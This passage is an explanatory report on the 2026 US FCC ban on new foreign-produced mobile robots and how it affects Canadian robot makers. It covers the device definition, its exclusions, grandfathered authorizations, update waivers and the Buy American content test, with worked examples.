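# How the US ban on new foreign-made robots affects Canadian robotics companies

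## What the United States banned and why Canadian companies are affected

On July 28, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, television and telecommunications, barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from receiving the approval they need to be sold in the United States. The ban applies to every foreign country, although commentators widely read it as aimed at China. On August 6, *Trump's ban on foreign robots has Canada's tech leaders worried* (Smith, 2026) reported that industry leaders feared the ban would slow growth in Canada and put pressure on companies to move to the United States. Two days later, *Canadian robotics companies caught up in U.S. ban on foreign-made bots* (Global News, 2026) reported companies' warnings that the restrictions could shut them out of their largest market.

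The ban covers "advanced robotic devices", the legal term for, roughly, networked ground robots that carry sensors and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms). These include humanoids, four-legged robots and the wheeled machines that move goods around warehouses. On the same day, the FCC took similar action against foreign-made power inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current.

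### How a communications regulator can keep a robot out

Almost every electronic device emits radio energy, either on purpose, like a Wi-Fi transmitter, or as a side effect, like a processor or power supply. The FCC has long regulated these emissions to keep devices from interfering with one another. Most electronic devices need its approval, called equipment authorization, before they can be imported, marketed or sold in the United States. According to *Covered List Roundup* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the requirement applies to virtually all products that emit radio energy, intentionally or not. It clearly covers a mobile robot with motors, processors and a wireless link.

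In an October 2025 order, the FCC (2025) defined "marketing" to include leasing a product, offering it for sale and advertising it. The restriction therefore starts to apply well before a robot reaches the border.

For most of the program's history, authorization depended on whether a device's emissions stayed within technical limits. In 2021, the FCC began the Covered List, which names communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans. The FCC's final rule *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2023) later tied the list to market access by barring listed equipment from receiving an authorization.

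Suppose a company in Ontario finishes a new warehouse robot in September 2026. Even if the robot passes the same radio tests as the company's earlier models, the company, like every applicant, must also certify that its product is not covered equipment. Since July 28, that certification has amounted to stating that the product is not a foreign-produced advanced robotic device, which the company cannot truthfully do. Without the certification, it cannot get the authorization it needs to lawfully import, market or sell the robot in the United States.

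The possible consequences of going ahead anyway include fines, cease-and-desist orders and seizure of the equipment, according to *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Sellers further down the chain also have reason to check. In July 2026 the FCC interpreted its marketing rules to cover online marketplaces that carry other sellers' products, and told them to display each device's FCC identification number at the point of sale, according to *Tip of the Spear*, a briefing by Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Holland & Knight.

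The FCC is still adapting a program built for radio compliance to this new purpose. According to Goel and colleagues, it spent the late summer taking comments on whether to require certification, its stricter form of approval, for every device in the sectors on the list, including devices made in the United States. It also asked whether authorizations should expire. Neither idea was final when they wrote in August, but either would make FCC approval matter more to robot makers than it does now.

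The July 28 listing applies only to new models. According to a fact sheet the FCC (2026) issued that day, companies may continue to import and sell models that the FCC had already authorized, and owners may continue to use robots they have bought. The listing also does not affect sales to the federal government or federal agencies' use of the robots. This exemption is odd for a measure based on national security, but it helps Canadian companies with federal customers. The listing blocks sales of new models to private buyers and to state and local governments.

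### Who decided

The FCC did not itself assess whether foreign robots are dangerous. Its authority comes from the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which became law in March 2020. In a November 2025 rulemaking notice, the FCC (2025) said the Act requires it to publish a list "based solely on specific determinations" by sources that the Act names, including an interagency body of the executive branch with appropriate national security expertise.

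The White House convened such a body. On July 27, 2026 it sent the FCC two documents called National Security Determinations, one on power inverters and one on robots. The robot determination concluded that all foreign-produced advanced robotic devices should go on the Covered List because dependence on foreign robots weakens US supply chains and networked robots create a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure. It made an exception for cases where the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) finds that a particular robot or class of robots does not pose these risks. The FCC calls such an exception a Conditional Approval.

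The next day, the FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau found that each document was a "specific determination" within the meaning of the Act and concluded that the FCC was therefore "required" to list the equipment (FCC, 2026). The bureau also accepted the determination's definitions of "foreign-produced" and "advanced robotic devices" unchanged. The interagency body's definitions therefore decide whether a Canadian robot may enter the US market. *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), an earlier Wiley alert, calls that body "unnamed".

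*FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, observes that the FCC treats a listing as mandatory once it receives a qualifying determination. Goel and colleagues likewise write that the agency does not reopen the finding of a threat. But the FCC was also willing to act. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed the determinations and spoke of acting "in lock step" with the national security agencies.

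The Department of War, not the FCC, judges whether a robot is harmless, and it is the only department that can grant an exception for robots. A Canadian manufacturer would therefore achieve little by persuading the FCC that its robot is harmless.

Challenging a listing in court is slow compared with making one. Goel and colleagues note that the FCC has argued in litigation that challengers must first ask the full Commission to review the decision, because a bureau announces these listings. FCC rules also generally bar challengers from raising arguments with the Commission that the bureau had no chance to consider. A company could spend a long time inside the agency before a judge considered the merits of its case. The interagency judgment that starts the listing process, by contrast, can require little time or formal procedure. Goel and colleagues see this imbalance as one reason the administration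 has turned to the FCC, even though the Commerce Department already has powers to restrict foreign technology.

The same process can also narrow a listing. On August 19 the Department of War sent the FCC a second determination on power inverters, and on August 20 the FCC (2026) rewrote that entry. It removed inverters that cannot feed power into the grid and inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit, but made explicit that wired connections count as well as wireless ones. The drone listing was also narrowed, and Morrison Foerster recount that the first exemptions came within about two weeks of the original listing. The August notice changed nothing for robots, but it shows that the July wording could still change and that a revision in Canada's favor would have to start with the national security agencies.

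### From named companies to places of production

Canadian companies had little reason to worry about the Covered List in its early years, because a company could largely ignore it unless it was listed or had ties to a listed company. The first entries, in March 2021, were five Chinese manufacturers, including the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Later entries included the Russian software company Kaspersky and several Chinese telephone carriers.

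That changed in December 2025, when the FCC first listed a whole category of products by where they come from.

| Date of listing | What the FCC listed | What identifies the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| March 12, 2021 | Equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua | The company |
| December 22, 2025 | Drones and critical drone components | Place of production |
| March 23, 2026 | Consumer routers | Place of production |
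| July 28, 2026 | Power inverters | Place of production |
| July 28, 2026 | Advanced robotic devices | Place of production |

Sidley counts the inverter and robot entries as the third and fourth of this kind in eight months. In *The FCC Covered List*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Badgi (2026) likewise describes a list that has grown from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of foreign technology. The FCC still lists individual suppliers as well. On July 7, 2026, it added the international telecommunications services of one company, Digitalsystem Technology.

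The government needed a finding about Huawei to list that company's equipment, but listing every foreign-produced robot required a finding that production abroad is itself the risk, regardless of the producer. The 2019 Act covers equipment "produced or provided by any entity" that is determined to pose an unacceptable risk. That wording most naturally refers to a named supplier, but the FCC has treated a determination about a whole category as enough.

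The ban depends on where a company produces a robot, not on the company's nationality. A robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless it qualifies as a "domestic end product", a category from US procurement law. To qualify, it must be manufactured in the United States, and US components must exceed a set share of the cost of all its components. A robot that a Canadian-owned company builds in Ontario fails the first requirement, as a robot built in Shenzhen does, even if it uses Canadian software and no Chinese parts. An American company's robot also fails if it is built in Canada. The ban does not cover robots that a Canadian company manufactures in the United States with enough US components.

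The certification that a Canadian applicant must sign concerns the robot's production and does not mention China. The applicant therefore cannot rely on the common view that the ban is aimed at China, though that view may well be right. The Associated Press report *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) named China as the target in its headline and noted that China holds roughly 85 percent of the world market for humanoid robots. Smith found that Beijing also appeared to see itself as the target. Morrison Foerster call the prohibition "country-agnostic on its face but widely understood to target technology produced in China".

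The US government also had a narrower model in the Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, meaning cars that exchange data over wireless networks. Like robots, these cars are mobile, networked and full of sensors, and Sidley notes that the robot definition borrows from the rule. The vehicle rule applies only where there is a link to China or Russia, and it phases in by model year, starting with 2027 for software and 2030 for connectivity hardware. The robot listing requires no such link and took effect immediately. Under a robot rule built on the Commerce pattern, a Canadian company with no Chinese or Russian connection would have faced little risk, and one with Chinese suppliers would have had time to replace them.

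Listing robots by where they are produced is in one respect less restrictive than listing companies by name. The FCC said in its July notice that the rules for companies "identified" on the Covered List do not apply here, because the new entries identify no company. A Canadian robot maker therefore does not become a listed entity and can still seek authorization for products outside the listed categories. As *Covered List Roundup* explains, the FCC now refuses authorization to certain devices that contain chips or other "logic-bearing" components from companies named on the list, and in October 2026 it blocked two products because of components from a Huawei subsidiary. That restriction does not cover a company's components merely because its robots are foreign-produced. An American manufacturer can therefore use a Canadian company's control board in its own robot without triggering the restriction,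 although the board would count as foreign content in determining whether the finished robot is a domestic end product.

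## Which robots are barred and which may still be sold

A company that builds robots in Canada can keep selling a model in the United States without an exception if the model falls outside the legal definition of an advanced robotic device or if the FCC authorized it before July 28, 2026. A machine outside the definition stays outside unless the wording changes. An earlier authorization becomes less useful over time because the company is allowed to change very little about the robot it covers.

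### The definition, part by part

The National Security Determination applies to "a mechanical mobile device" that meets several requirements, and a machine that fails any one of them is outside the ban. The law firm Steptoe reproduces the requirements in full in its alert *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*.

The machine must be capable of "locomotion, obstacle avoidance, navigation, or movement on the ground". Any one of these is enough, so a cart that moves but cannot avoid obstacles still qualifies. Wheels, tracks and legs all count. Sidley reads the phrase as describing a machine that moves on the ground, which would exclude a robotic boat. However, the wording leaves some room to argue that "navigation" of any kind qualifies.

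The machine must also operate "at a distance from a human operator or supervisor", whether it follows commands or responds to sensor data. The definition sets no minimum distance. The machine does not have to be autonomous, so a tracked robot that someone steers by remote control from a van qualifies. The definition appears to exclude machines that a person rides, pushes or wears, such as a forklift with a driver in the seat or a powered exoskeleton. A forklift that can work with or without a driver would probably count.

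This requirement also decided how the FCC treats automated guided vehicles, an older kind of warehouse vehicle that follows a fixed path, such as a magnetic strip in the floor. The FCC addressed these vehicles in an August 20 update to its answers to frequently asked questions (FAQ). According to Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), a guided vehicle can count as an advanced robotic device despite its fixed route because it works away from its operator. The definition did not change, but FCC staff interpret it in the FAQ, so companies have to check the FAQ as well as the list.

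The ban covers only robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, including any ground station or docking station. A three-pound robot vacuum with a two-pound charging dock counts as a five-pound device. The threshold exempts many toys and classroom robots, but almost nothing sold to factories or warehouses.

The remaining requirements concern the machine's components. It must have a sensor "capable of perceiving its environment". The definition doesn't specify the sensor's type or quality, so cameras, laser scanners and ultrasonic range finders all appear to qualify.

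It also needs a component that can provide a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction. Ordinary Wi-Fi and cellular modems are many times faster. Wired connections count too, so a robot with an Ethernet port still meets this requirement if the manufacturer removes its Wi-Fi card. The requirement is based on what the component can do, so it applies even if the customer never connects the robot.

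A manufacturer could try selling the robot without a network component and letting the customer add one. The August revision closed that gap for power inverters. Crowell explains that the inverter entry now covers a device merely designed to accept a connectivity component. The robot definition still uses the word "contains", so a robot with an empty slot may fall outside it. This is a weak basis for a business, because most buyers of warehouse robots want machines that report to a central system, and the agencies could copy the inverter wording into the robot definition at any time.

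Finally, to meet the definition, a robot must have software that controls its autonomous navigation, movement perception, data collection or remote command. The software may run on the robot or elsewhere, so moving the navigation system to a server in Toronto or Texas would not take the robot out of the definition. Software here includes firmware and AI model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Sidley, which calls the listing the most consequential measure yet directed at AI's hardware layer, notes that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from. Software helps determine whether a machine is an advanced robotic device, but Canadian software does not make a robot foreign-produced.

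### What the definition leaves out

The determination excludes six groups of machines, and some of them face separate restrictions.

Connected vehicles are one excluded group. The determination uses the Commerce Department's term for them but drops its weight limit of 10,000 pounds, so heavy self-driving trucks are also outside the robot listing. The exclusion covers only vehicles made primarily for public streets, roads and highways. Sidley says the ban clearly covers sidewalk delivery robots. By the same reasoning, this exclusion would not cover autonomous tractors or mine vehicles, which are made for fields or pits.

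Vehicles that operate only on a rail line are also exempt. This plainly includes trains, but it is less clear whether it includes warehouse shuttles that run on tracks inside storage racks. A company that sells such shuttles should ask FCC staff before relying on the exemption. Underwater vehicles that can operate without a person on board are exempt as well.

The medical exclusion covers any product classified as a device under section 513 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, regardless of its route to market. This includes surgical robots, artificial limbs and powered wheelchairs. Working in a hospital does not make a robot that carries linen a medical device.

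Fixed industrial robots, which make up a large part of conventional factory automation, are also exempt. According to Steptoe, the determination names jointed arms, delta robots (whose parallel arms hang from a frame), gantry robots and SCARA robots (arms that move mainly in a horizontal plane).

The last group is drones, which have had their own entry on the Covered List since December 2025. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) lists the exceptions to that entry as of July 28. Drones may still receive authorizations until January 1, 2028 if they are on a Department of War agency's list of cleared models or qualify as domestic end products. Toy drones and drones with a Conditional Approval are also exempt. Any other Canadian-made drone is treated the same as a Canadian-made ground robot.

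The drone entry also covers "critical components", which Sidley describes as an open-ended list of eight categories, while the robot entry lists no components. The component restrictions therefore affect Canadian suppliers of flight controllers but not suppliers of wheel motors.

### Common products under the test

The table shows how the definition applies to typical products, assuming that the company makes the product in Canada, that any robot has a sensor, a network connection and control software, and that the FCC had not authorized the model before July 28.

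| Product | Barred? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot that finds its own way | Yes | The definition names autonomous mobile robots |
| Guided vehicle on a fixed path | Probably | The FCC's August FAQ says that such vehicles may qualify |
| Humanoid robot | Yes | The definition names humanoids |
| Four-legged inspection robot | Yes | The definition names quadrupeds |
| Robotic floor cleaner | Yes, above 4.4 pounds | The weight includes the dock |
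| Fixed industrial arm | No | The exclusion for stationary robots applies |
| The same arm on a mobile base | Yes | The combined machine moves on the ground |
| Motor or battery sold alone | No | A part is not a mobile device, and the entry lists no components |
| Navigation software sold alone | No | Software is not a mechanical device |

A "no" in the table means only that the robot listing does not apply. A fixed arm or a radio module may still need an ordinary equipment authorization.

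The ban can extend beyond industrial and military robots to household ones. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the FCC's FAQ confirms that robot vacuums and lawn mowers count if they meet the definition. The determination relies partly on a security flaw in household robots, so Sidley concludes that the agencies meant to include consumer products.

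A Canadian manufacturer can sell a new model of industrial arm in the United States as long as the arm stays in one place. If the manufacturer mounts the same arm, with the same controller and camera, on a wheeled base, the result is an advanced robotic device, which the ban covers. The manufacturer could instead sell the arm alone, as foreign content, to an American company that builds the mobile machine.

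Selling software or parts is a simpler way to avoid the ban. A Canadian company can license navigation software to an American robot maker without needing an authorization for the software. Sidley confirms that the ban does not cover actuators (motors or similar parts that produce movement) or batteries sold on their own.

### Models authorized before July 28

If a product meets the definition, whether it may still be sold depends on the date of its equipment authorization. The Wiley alert *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* explains that a company may continue to produce, import and market previously authorized models. A Canadian factory can therefore build more units of such a model in 2027 and ship them to the United States.

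Completing a robot before July 28 gives it no such protection. Sidley warns that the listing applies to a product the FCC had not yet authorized, even if the company had already developed it or placed it in inventory. Having passed laboratory tests makes no difference.

Morrison Foerster notes that any new model or variant needs a new authorization, even if it is similar to an authorized model. Companies often sell several versions of a robot under one brand name, and some may be authorized while others are not, so Sidley advises companies to check each model and its FCC identification number.

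### Changing an authorized robot

An authorization covers a device as the manufacturer described and tested it, but FCC rules normally let manufacturers make limited alterations, called permissive changes, without applying for a new authorization. A Class I change does not degrade the characteristics that the manufacturer reported and the FCC accepted, and it generally requires no filing. A Class II change degrades them but keeps the device within the FCC's technical limits. For a Class II change, the manufacturer must submit test results and wait for an acknowledgment before it markets the modified device.

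In October 2025 the FCC closed both routes for equipment on the Covered List, effective December. As a result, the July 28 listing also affected robots already on the market. They kept their authorizations but became covered equipment, so any alteration by their manufacturers, even a security patch, would have broken the rules.

The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the same day, allows Class I and Class II changes to the software and firmware of previously authorized robots until at least January 1, 2029, if the changes "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". These changes include all updates that keep a device working, such as patches for vulnerabilities and updates that maintain compatibility with different operating systems.

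Software updates often improve robots, for example by letting them plan shorter routes or recognize a new kind of pallet. It is not clear whether the waiver covers such updates, since they do not prevent harm and the robot would work without them. According to the Wiley alert, software changes that the waiver does not cover need a separate waiver. A cautious company would therefore release security patches separately from new features, so that a dispute over the features does not delay the patches.

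The FCC may well extend the end date. It first gave drones a similar waiver until January 2027, then extended it to January 2029 and widened it to include Class II changes. If the robot waiver lapses, manufacturers could keep selling authorized robots but could not patch them. That would undermine a measure meant to improve cybersecurity, so the FCC has a strong reason to extend the date.

The waiver does not cover any hardware changes. The FCC justified it as necessary to keep existing models operating safely, and a new motor or a better camera seldom serves that purpose. A waiver for hardware would also have allowed a manufacturer to replace a robot part by part until it was selling a new model under an old authorization.

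A manufacturer can petition for a separate waiver for hardware changes. According to Cooley (2026), a law firm that handles such petitions, the change should not improve the device's performance or alter its functions, the company should not use it to market a distinct model, and it should not replace a US-made component with a foreign one. These conditions would allow a manufacturer to replace a discontinued part with an equivalent one, but not to upgrade the device. The FCC has granted similar waivers for routers.

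Nemko, a testing company, writes that an authorized robot loses its protected status and becomes a new model if the manufacturer changes a "logic-bearing" component, meaning a part such as a processor that runs code. This consequence is harsher than the one Cooley describes, but the two accounts are compatible if Nemko is describing what happens without a hardware waiver. Under either account, a manufacturer has reason to get the FCC's permission before changing the part.

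### One robot over three years

A hypothetical Ontario company sells ten warehouse robots a month in the United States. The FCC authorized its current robot, Model A, in March 2025. The company finished testing Model B, which lifts 50 percent more, in June 2026, but its application for FCC authorization was still pending on July 28.

Little seems to change in the first year. Model B cannot enter the United States, so the company sells it in Canada and Europe and keeps a second production line open for Model A. In November 2026, an engineer finds a flaw in Model A's wireless software, and the company patches it under the waiver. Sales of Model A stay steady, but a few American customers waiting for Model B buy from a US manufacturer instead.

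In September 2027, the supplier of Model A's main processor board stops making it. The company buys the last 150 boards, enough for 15 months of American sales. It also petitions the FCC for permission to use a replacement. The only suitable board is faster than the old one, so the company proposes to limit it to the old speed and promises not to advertise the result as a new version. The petition has a more basic problem if it would replace a US-made board with a foreign one, such as a board from Taiwan. While the company waits for an answer, the January 1, 2028 deadline to apply for a Conditional Approval passes.

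The boards run out at the end of December 2028. Without a hardware waiver, the company may then no longer sell anything to private American buyers. If the FCC has not extended the software waiver, the company also can no longer patch the several hundred robots its customers already own. Large customers would have anticipated that date and might have stopped ordering months earlier. Even with a hardware waiver, the company would be selling a 2025 design in 2029, against competitors that had spent those years improving theirs.

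The company has kept its authorization for Model A throughout. How quickly a real company would lose sales depends on its product. A simple towing vehicle with long-lived industrial parts could remain competitive for a decade, while a robot built around a consumer-grade processor might run into supply problems within two years. Timing also matters, because a company that obtained authorizations for several new models shortly before July 28 has longer than one that was about to replace its whole range.

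### How safe the old authorizations are

The FCC can limit old authorizations, though the example assumes it won't. The October 2025 order that ended permissive changes also created a procedure for stopping the import and marketing of a covered device without revoking its authorization. Two FCC staff offices can use this procedure without a vote of the full Commission. They must publish a proposal that assesses the security risk and the economic and supply-chain effects, and they should give "particular weight" to the determination that put the equipment on the Covered List.

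The FCC has already used this power once. On March 27, 2026, it proposed to stop imports of certain older equipment that it had added to the Covered List in 2024 or earlier. It adopted the measure on June 26, which took effect on July 16, ten days after official publication. The staff offices kept that period short because a longer delay might have encouraged importers to rush in more shipments.

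The FCC next turned to drones, opening a proceeding on July 17 on certain previously authorized foreign drones and on equipment from the Chinese drone maker DJI, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing*. Rupprecht Law says the proceeding targets nine named companies. On July 21 the FCC made a separate proposal that would apply to drones based on what they can do, regardless of who makes them.

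In the FCC's *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Foreign-Produced Military-Grade Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), the staff offices proposed to stop imports and sales of previously authorized foreign drones that count as "military-grade". Any one of seven characteristics would be enough:

- a takeoff weight of 55 pounds or more
- the ability to spray pesticides or similar substances
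- a thermal imaging sensor
- a lidar sensor, which measures distance with laser light
- status as a drone docking station
- a special design for carrying a defense article
- the ability to fly in coordinated swarms, including for light shows

Under the proposal, owners could keep flying drones they had already bought, and sales for federal government use would continue. Importers would have to stop within 180 days of publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The FCC (2026) published the proposal there on August 3, and the comment period ended on September 2. The 180 days presumably run from publication of a final decision, as the ten days did in June. No final decision had appeared by December 1, when *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026), an article in the firearms magazine *Recoil*, still described the rules as proposed.

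The proposal does not apply to ground robots, and the FCC has not announced a similar one for them, but much of its reasoning would apply to robots too. The staff offices argued that the drone determination covered foreign-produced drones in general and so "necessarily" included those already authorized. The robot determination is just as general. The offices also counted new investment in American factories, "given the loss of foreign-produced supply", as a likely benefit of the cutoff, and the FCC could make the same argument for robots.

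The characteristics in the FCC's drone criteria should also worry robot makers, because many warehouse robots use lidar to navigate. If the FCC applied the same criteria to ground robots, it would classify these machines as military-grade.

Other parts of the reasoning apply less well to robots. The staff offices expected little economic harm because military-grade drones are a minority of the market and American companies already make many of the more advanced models. They would need to show that removing any robots would also do little harm, and customers who had built their warehouses around a foreign system would object strongly. The 180-day period also suggests that the FCC would give more notice for widely used products than it gave in June.

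The FCC opened the drone proceedings about seven months after it listed foreign drones. The same interval would put a robot proposal in late February 2027, though the FCC doesn't have to follow the same sequence. A Canadian company can therefore rely on an old authorization for now, but not for the length of a multi-year supply contract. A Conditional Approval would offer more assurance, because the drone proposal would exempt drones that have one from the cutoff, but not drones with only an old authorization.

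### Bringing in robots for testing

Companies often send a few units to a laboratory or a prospective customer before they apply for authorization. The July 21 drone proposal would still allow imports for "commercial testing and product development". The FCC's FAQ on the drone listing also gives some guidance on testing and evaluation, according to Mondaq's *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications for Sweeping Prohibition of Foreign-Made Drones*.

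The July 28 robot notice and the update waiver contain no matching provision. The FCC's general import rules have long let companies bring in limited numbers of unauthorized devices for testing, as long as they do not sell them. The robot listing withholds authorization, and the testing rule is for devices without it, so a Canadian company can reasonably argue that the rule still applies to its robots. FCC staff advise applicants and test laboratories on the listing's effects, and a company would be wise to get their answer before shipping anything.

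Even if the rule applies, it would have limited commercial use, because the FCC defines marketing so broadly that a paid trial in an American warehouse would probably count. The company could test its new robot in the United States, but it would need a Conditional Approval before accepting an order from a private customer.

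## How the rule decides that a robot is foreign-made

A company can sell a new advanced robotic device in the United States without an exception if it qualifies as a domestic end product. According to Steptoe, the National Security Determination takes that category from 48 CFR § 25.101(a), part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for US government purchasing. Sidley notes that no earlier entry on the Covered List took its definition from a trade-law standard.

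The standard implements the Buy American statute, which restricts federal agencies' purchases of foreign goods. The robot ban applies this standard to sales outside the federal government.

### The two-part test

Under the regulation *25.101 General*, a product counts as domestic if it is manufactured in the United States and US components make up more than a set share of its total component cost. That share is 65 percent for items delivered from 2024 through 2028 and 75 percent for those delivered from 2029.

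US content = cost of US components ÷ cost of all components

For every dollar of foreign parts, a robot therefore needs more than about $1.86 of US parts today and more than $3 from 2029.

*25.003 Definitions* defines a component as an article, material or supply "incorporated directly into an end product". A drive motor bolted into a robot is a component, but the copper wire inside the motor is not. A US-made motor therefore counts in full as US content, even if its wire and magnets are foreign. A component of unknown origin counts as foreign.

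The cost of a part that the manufacturer buys is the purchase price plus transport to the assembly plant and any applicable duty. The cost of a part that it makes itself includes production, transport and a share of overhead, but not profit. The cost of manufacturing the finished robot does not count. A company that moves final assembly to Michigan meets the first condition, but the wages it pays there do not count toward the second.

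The definition does not mention software. A Canadian company's spending on its own navigation software is probably not a component cost, so it should not count against the robot. Software that comes installed on a purchased computer is part of that computer's price.

The rule includes duties in the cost of foreign parts, so a tariff can make a US-built robot count as foreign-made. Suppose a robot has $14,000 of US parts and $6,000 of foreign parts, which gives it 70 percent US content. A 30 percent duty on the foreign parts raises their cost to $7,800 and lowers US content to 64.2 percent, so the same robot now fails.

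A separate content rule applies when iron and steel make up more than half of a product's component cost. Foreign iron and steel, including Canadian steel, must then make up less than 5 percent of the cost of all components. This rule would cover few robots full of sensors, batteries and electronics, but it might cover a heavy, simple towing vehicle.

### Conflicting official summaries

The FCC's robot FAQ, as described by K&L Gates, differs from the regulation. The FAQ gives the 2029 threshold as 70 percent and measures US parts against the device's "total value", while the regulation sets 75 percent and measures them against component cost. The FCC's revised entry for power inverters, which Cooley reproduces, matches the regulation on both points, so 75 percent is the safer figure for a manufacturer to plan for.

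The Department of War used another denominator in a January determination on drones, attached to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026). Its summary of the test compared domestic components with "the total cost of the finished product", which would make the test much harder to meet. A robot with $14,000 of US parts, $6,000 of foreign parts and $5,000 of assembly costs has 70 percent US content under the regulation but only 56 percent under this summary. The regulation should prevail, since the robot determination refers directly to it, but the department that wrote the summary also decides on exceptions.

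It is also unclear how the 2029 increase will work. In procurement, the threshold depends on when the government receives each item, so a contract that runs past 2028 must normally meet the higher threshold for later deliveries. An FCC authorization, however, covers a model and can last for years. If a company obtains one in 2028 for a robot with 70 percent US content, units sold in 2029 would count as foreign-produced under the procurement approach, but the FCC might look only at the date of authorization. Sidley describes a qualifying robot as permanently outside the ban. Morrison Foerster warns that a device that narrowly passes now may fail in 2029. The second view is safer for a company designing a robot today.

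### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a Canadian company builds a robot from $20,000 of components: $9,000 from the United States, $7,000 from Canada and $4,000 from China. Prices stay constant throughout.

| Version | US parts | Canadian parts | Chinese parts | US content | Result through 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built in Ontario | $9,000 | $7,000 | $4,000 | 45% | Fails, because it is not made in the United States |
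| Built in Michigan with the same parts | $9,000 | $7,000 | $4,000 | 45% | Fails on content |
| Built in Michigan, Canadian parts replace Chinese | $9,000 | $11,000 | $0 | 45% | Fails on content |
| Built in Michigan, US parts replace Chinese | $13,000 | $7,000 | $0 | 65% | Fails, because the share must exceed 65% |
| Built in Michigan, US parts replace Canadian | $16,000 | $0 | $4,000 | 80% | Passes |

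The Ontario version would fail even if every component came from the United States. Moving production to Michigan would solve that problem but leave the company 20 percentage points short, and replacing its Chinese suppliers with Canadian ones would not help.

Replacing the Chinese parts with US parts brings the robot's US share to exactly 65 percent. It still fails because the share must be above 65 percent, but the company could pass by also buying a $50 cable from an American supplier instead of a Canadian one. From 2029, US parts would have to exceed $15,000, so even with no Chinese parts, the company would have to cut its Canadian parts from $7,000 to less than $5,000.

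The last version has no Canadian parts but keeps all its Chinese ones, and it passes under both thresholds. The test measures how much of a robot is American and makes no distinction among foreign countries. (The FCC's separate restriction on components from listed companies could still block particular Chinese parts.)

Real prices would change these results, and a higher price for the same US parts could help a robot pass. If US replacements for the Chinese parts cost $6,000 instead of $4,000, US content would be $15,000 out of $22,000, or 68 percent, and the robot would pass until the end of 2028.

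Where a supplier makes a subassembly can matter as much as the origin of the parts inside it. Suppose an American supplier manufactures a drive unit from $5,000 of the Canadian motors and gears. The whole drive unit then counts as a US component. Even if it were priced at only $5,000, the original Michigan robot's US content would rise from 45 to 70 percent. But the regulation does not define "manufactured", so a company could not safely assume that a drive unit counts as US-made if the supplier did little more than bolt Canadian parts together.

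### Why Canadian parts get no credit

For its own purchases, the Department of War uses a version of the test that would treat Canadian parts much better. *225.101 General*, the defense counterpart of the regulation, sets the same thresholds but counts "U.S. and qualifying country components" together. Qualifying countries, which include Canada, are those with reciprocal defense procurement agreements with the United States.

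Under the defense rule, $16,000 of the original Michigan robot's $20,000 in parts would qualify. That is 80 percent, enough to pass both today and in 2029 without changing suppliers. Sidley points out that the robot determination does not incorporate the defense rule. The department could therefore count the robot as domestic when buying it for a military warehouse, even though the ban would treat it as foreign-produced if a private warehouse wanted to buy it.

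The agencies have not explained why they chose the civilian version. It fits their stated concern about dependence on foreign supply, because a Canadian factory is still a foreign supplier. But the defense rule already provides a workable way to count allied parts, and the agencies could adopt it by changing only the determination's definition. A robot built in Ontario would still count as foreign-made, because both versions require manufacture in the United States.

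A rewritten version of the procurement rules, *FAR Overhaul*, would also treat foreign components as domestic if an agency finds that the United States does not produce enough of that kind of component at satisfactory quality. That could matter for specialized motors or sensors. But the rewrite has not yet been added to the codified definition, which contains no such provision for components. It is also unclear which agency would make the finding when no agency is buying the robot.

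### Whether North American origin helps

Many Canadian exporters already keep records showing that their goods originate in North America under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA, or CUSMA in Canada), but those records do not help a robot pass this test.

In the procurement rules, *25.003 Definitions* limits "United States" to the 50 states, the District of Columbia and outlying areas, and the content test counts only components from those places. *FAR Overhaul* states that the Buy American test of origin "is different from" the one used under trade agreements, which depends on substantial transformation, meaning whether work in a country turned the materials into a new and different article. A robot made in Canada can pass the trade-agreement test and still fail the Buy American test.

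Trade agreements help Canadian companies sell to the US government. For covered purchases, agencies must treat eligible foreign products on equal terms with domestic ones. Canada is eligible under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, not the USMCA, whose procurement chapter applies only between the United States and Mexico. The definitions therefore list Mexico, but not Canada, as a free trade agreement country.

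A Canadian robot is still foreign even when it receives this equal treatment. The regulation defines an eligible product as "a foreign end product" that a trade agreement protects from discrimination in a particular purchase. The robot ban adopts the distinction between domestic and foreign products but not the trade-agreement exceptions that apply in procurement.

USMCA origin could still matter indirectly. If it lets a Canadian motor enter the United States duty-free, the motor's cost includes no duty, so the motor contributes less to the robot's foreign content. Canada might also argue that the ban violates the agreement's general rules on trade in goods, but that would be a dispute between governments and would not allow a company to certify its Ontario-built robot as a domestic end product.

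### The waiver for off-the-shelf products

The content requirement could matter little for robots built in the United States, because procurement law waives it for commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) items. These are, roughly, commercial products that suppliers already sell in substantial quantities and offer to the government without modification. The waiver does not remove the US manufacturing requirement, and it generally does not apply to products made mostly of iron or steel.

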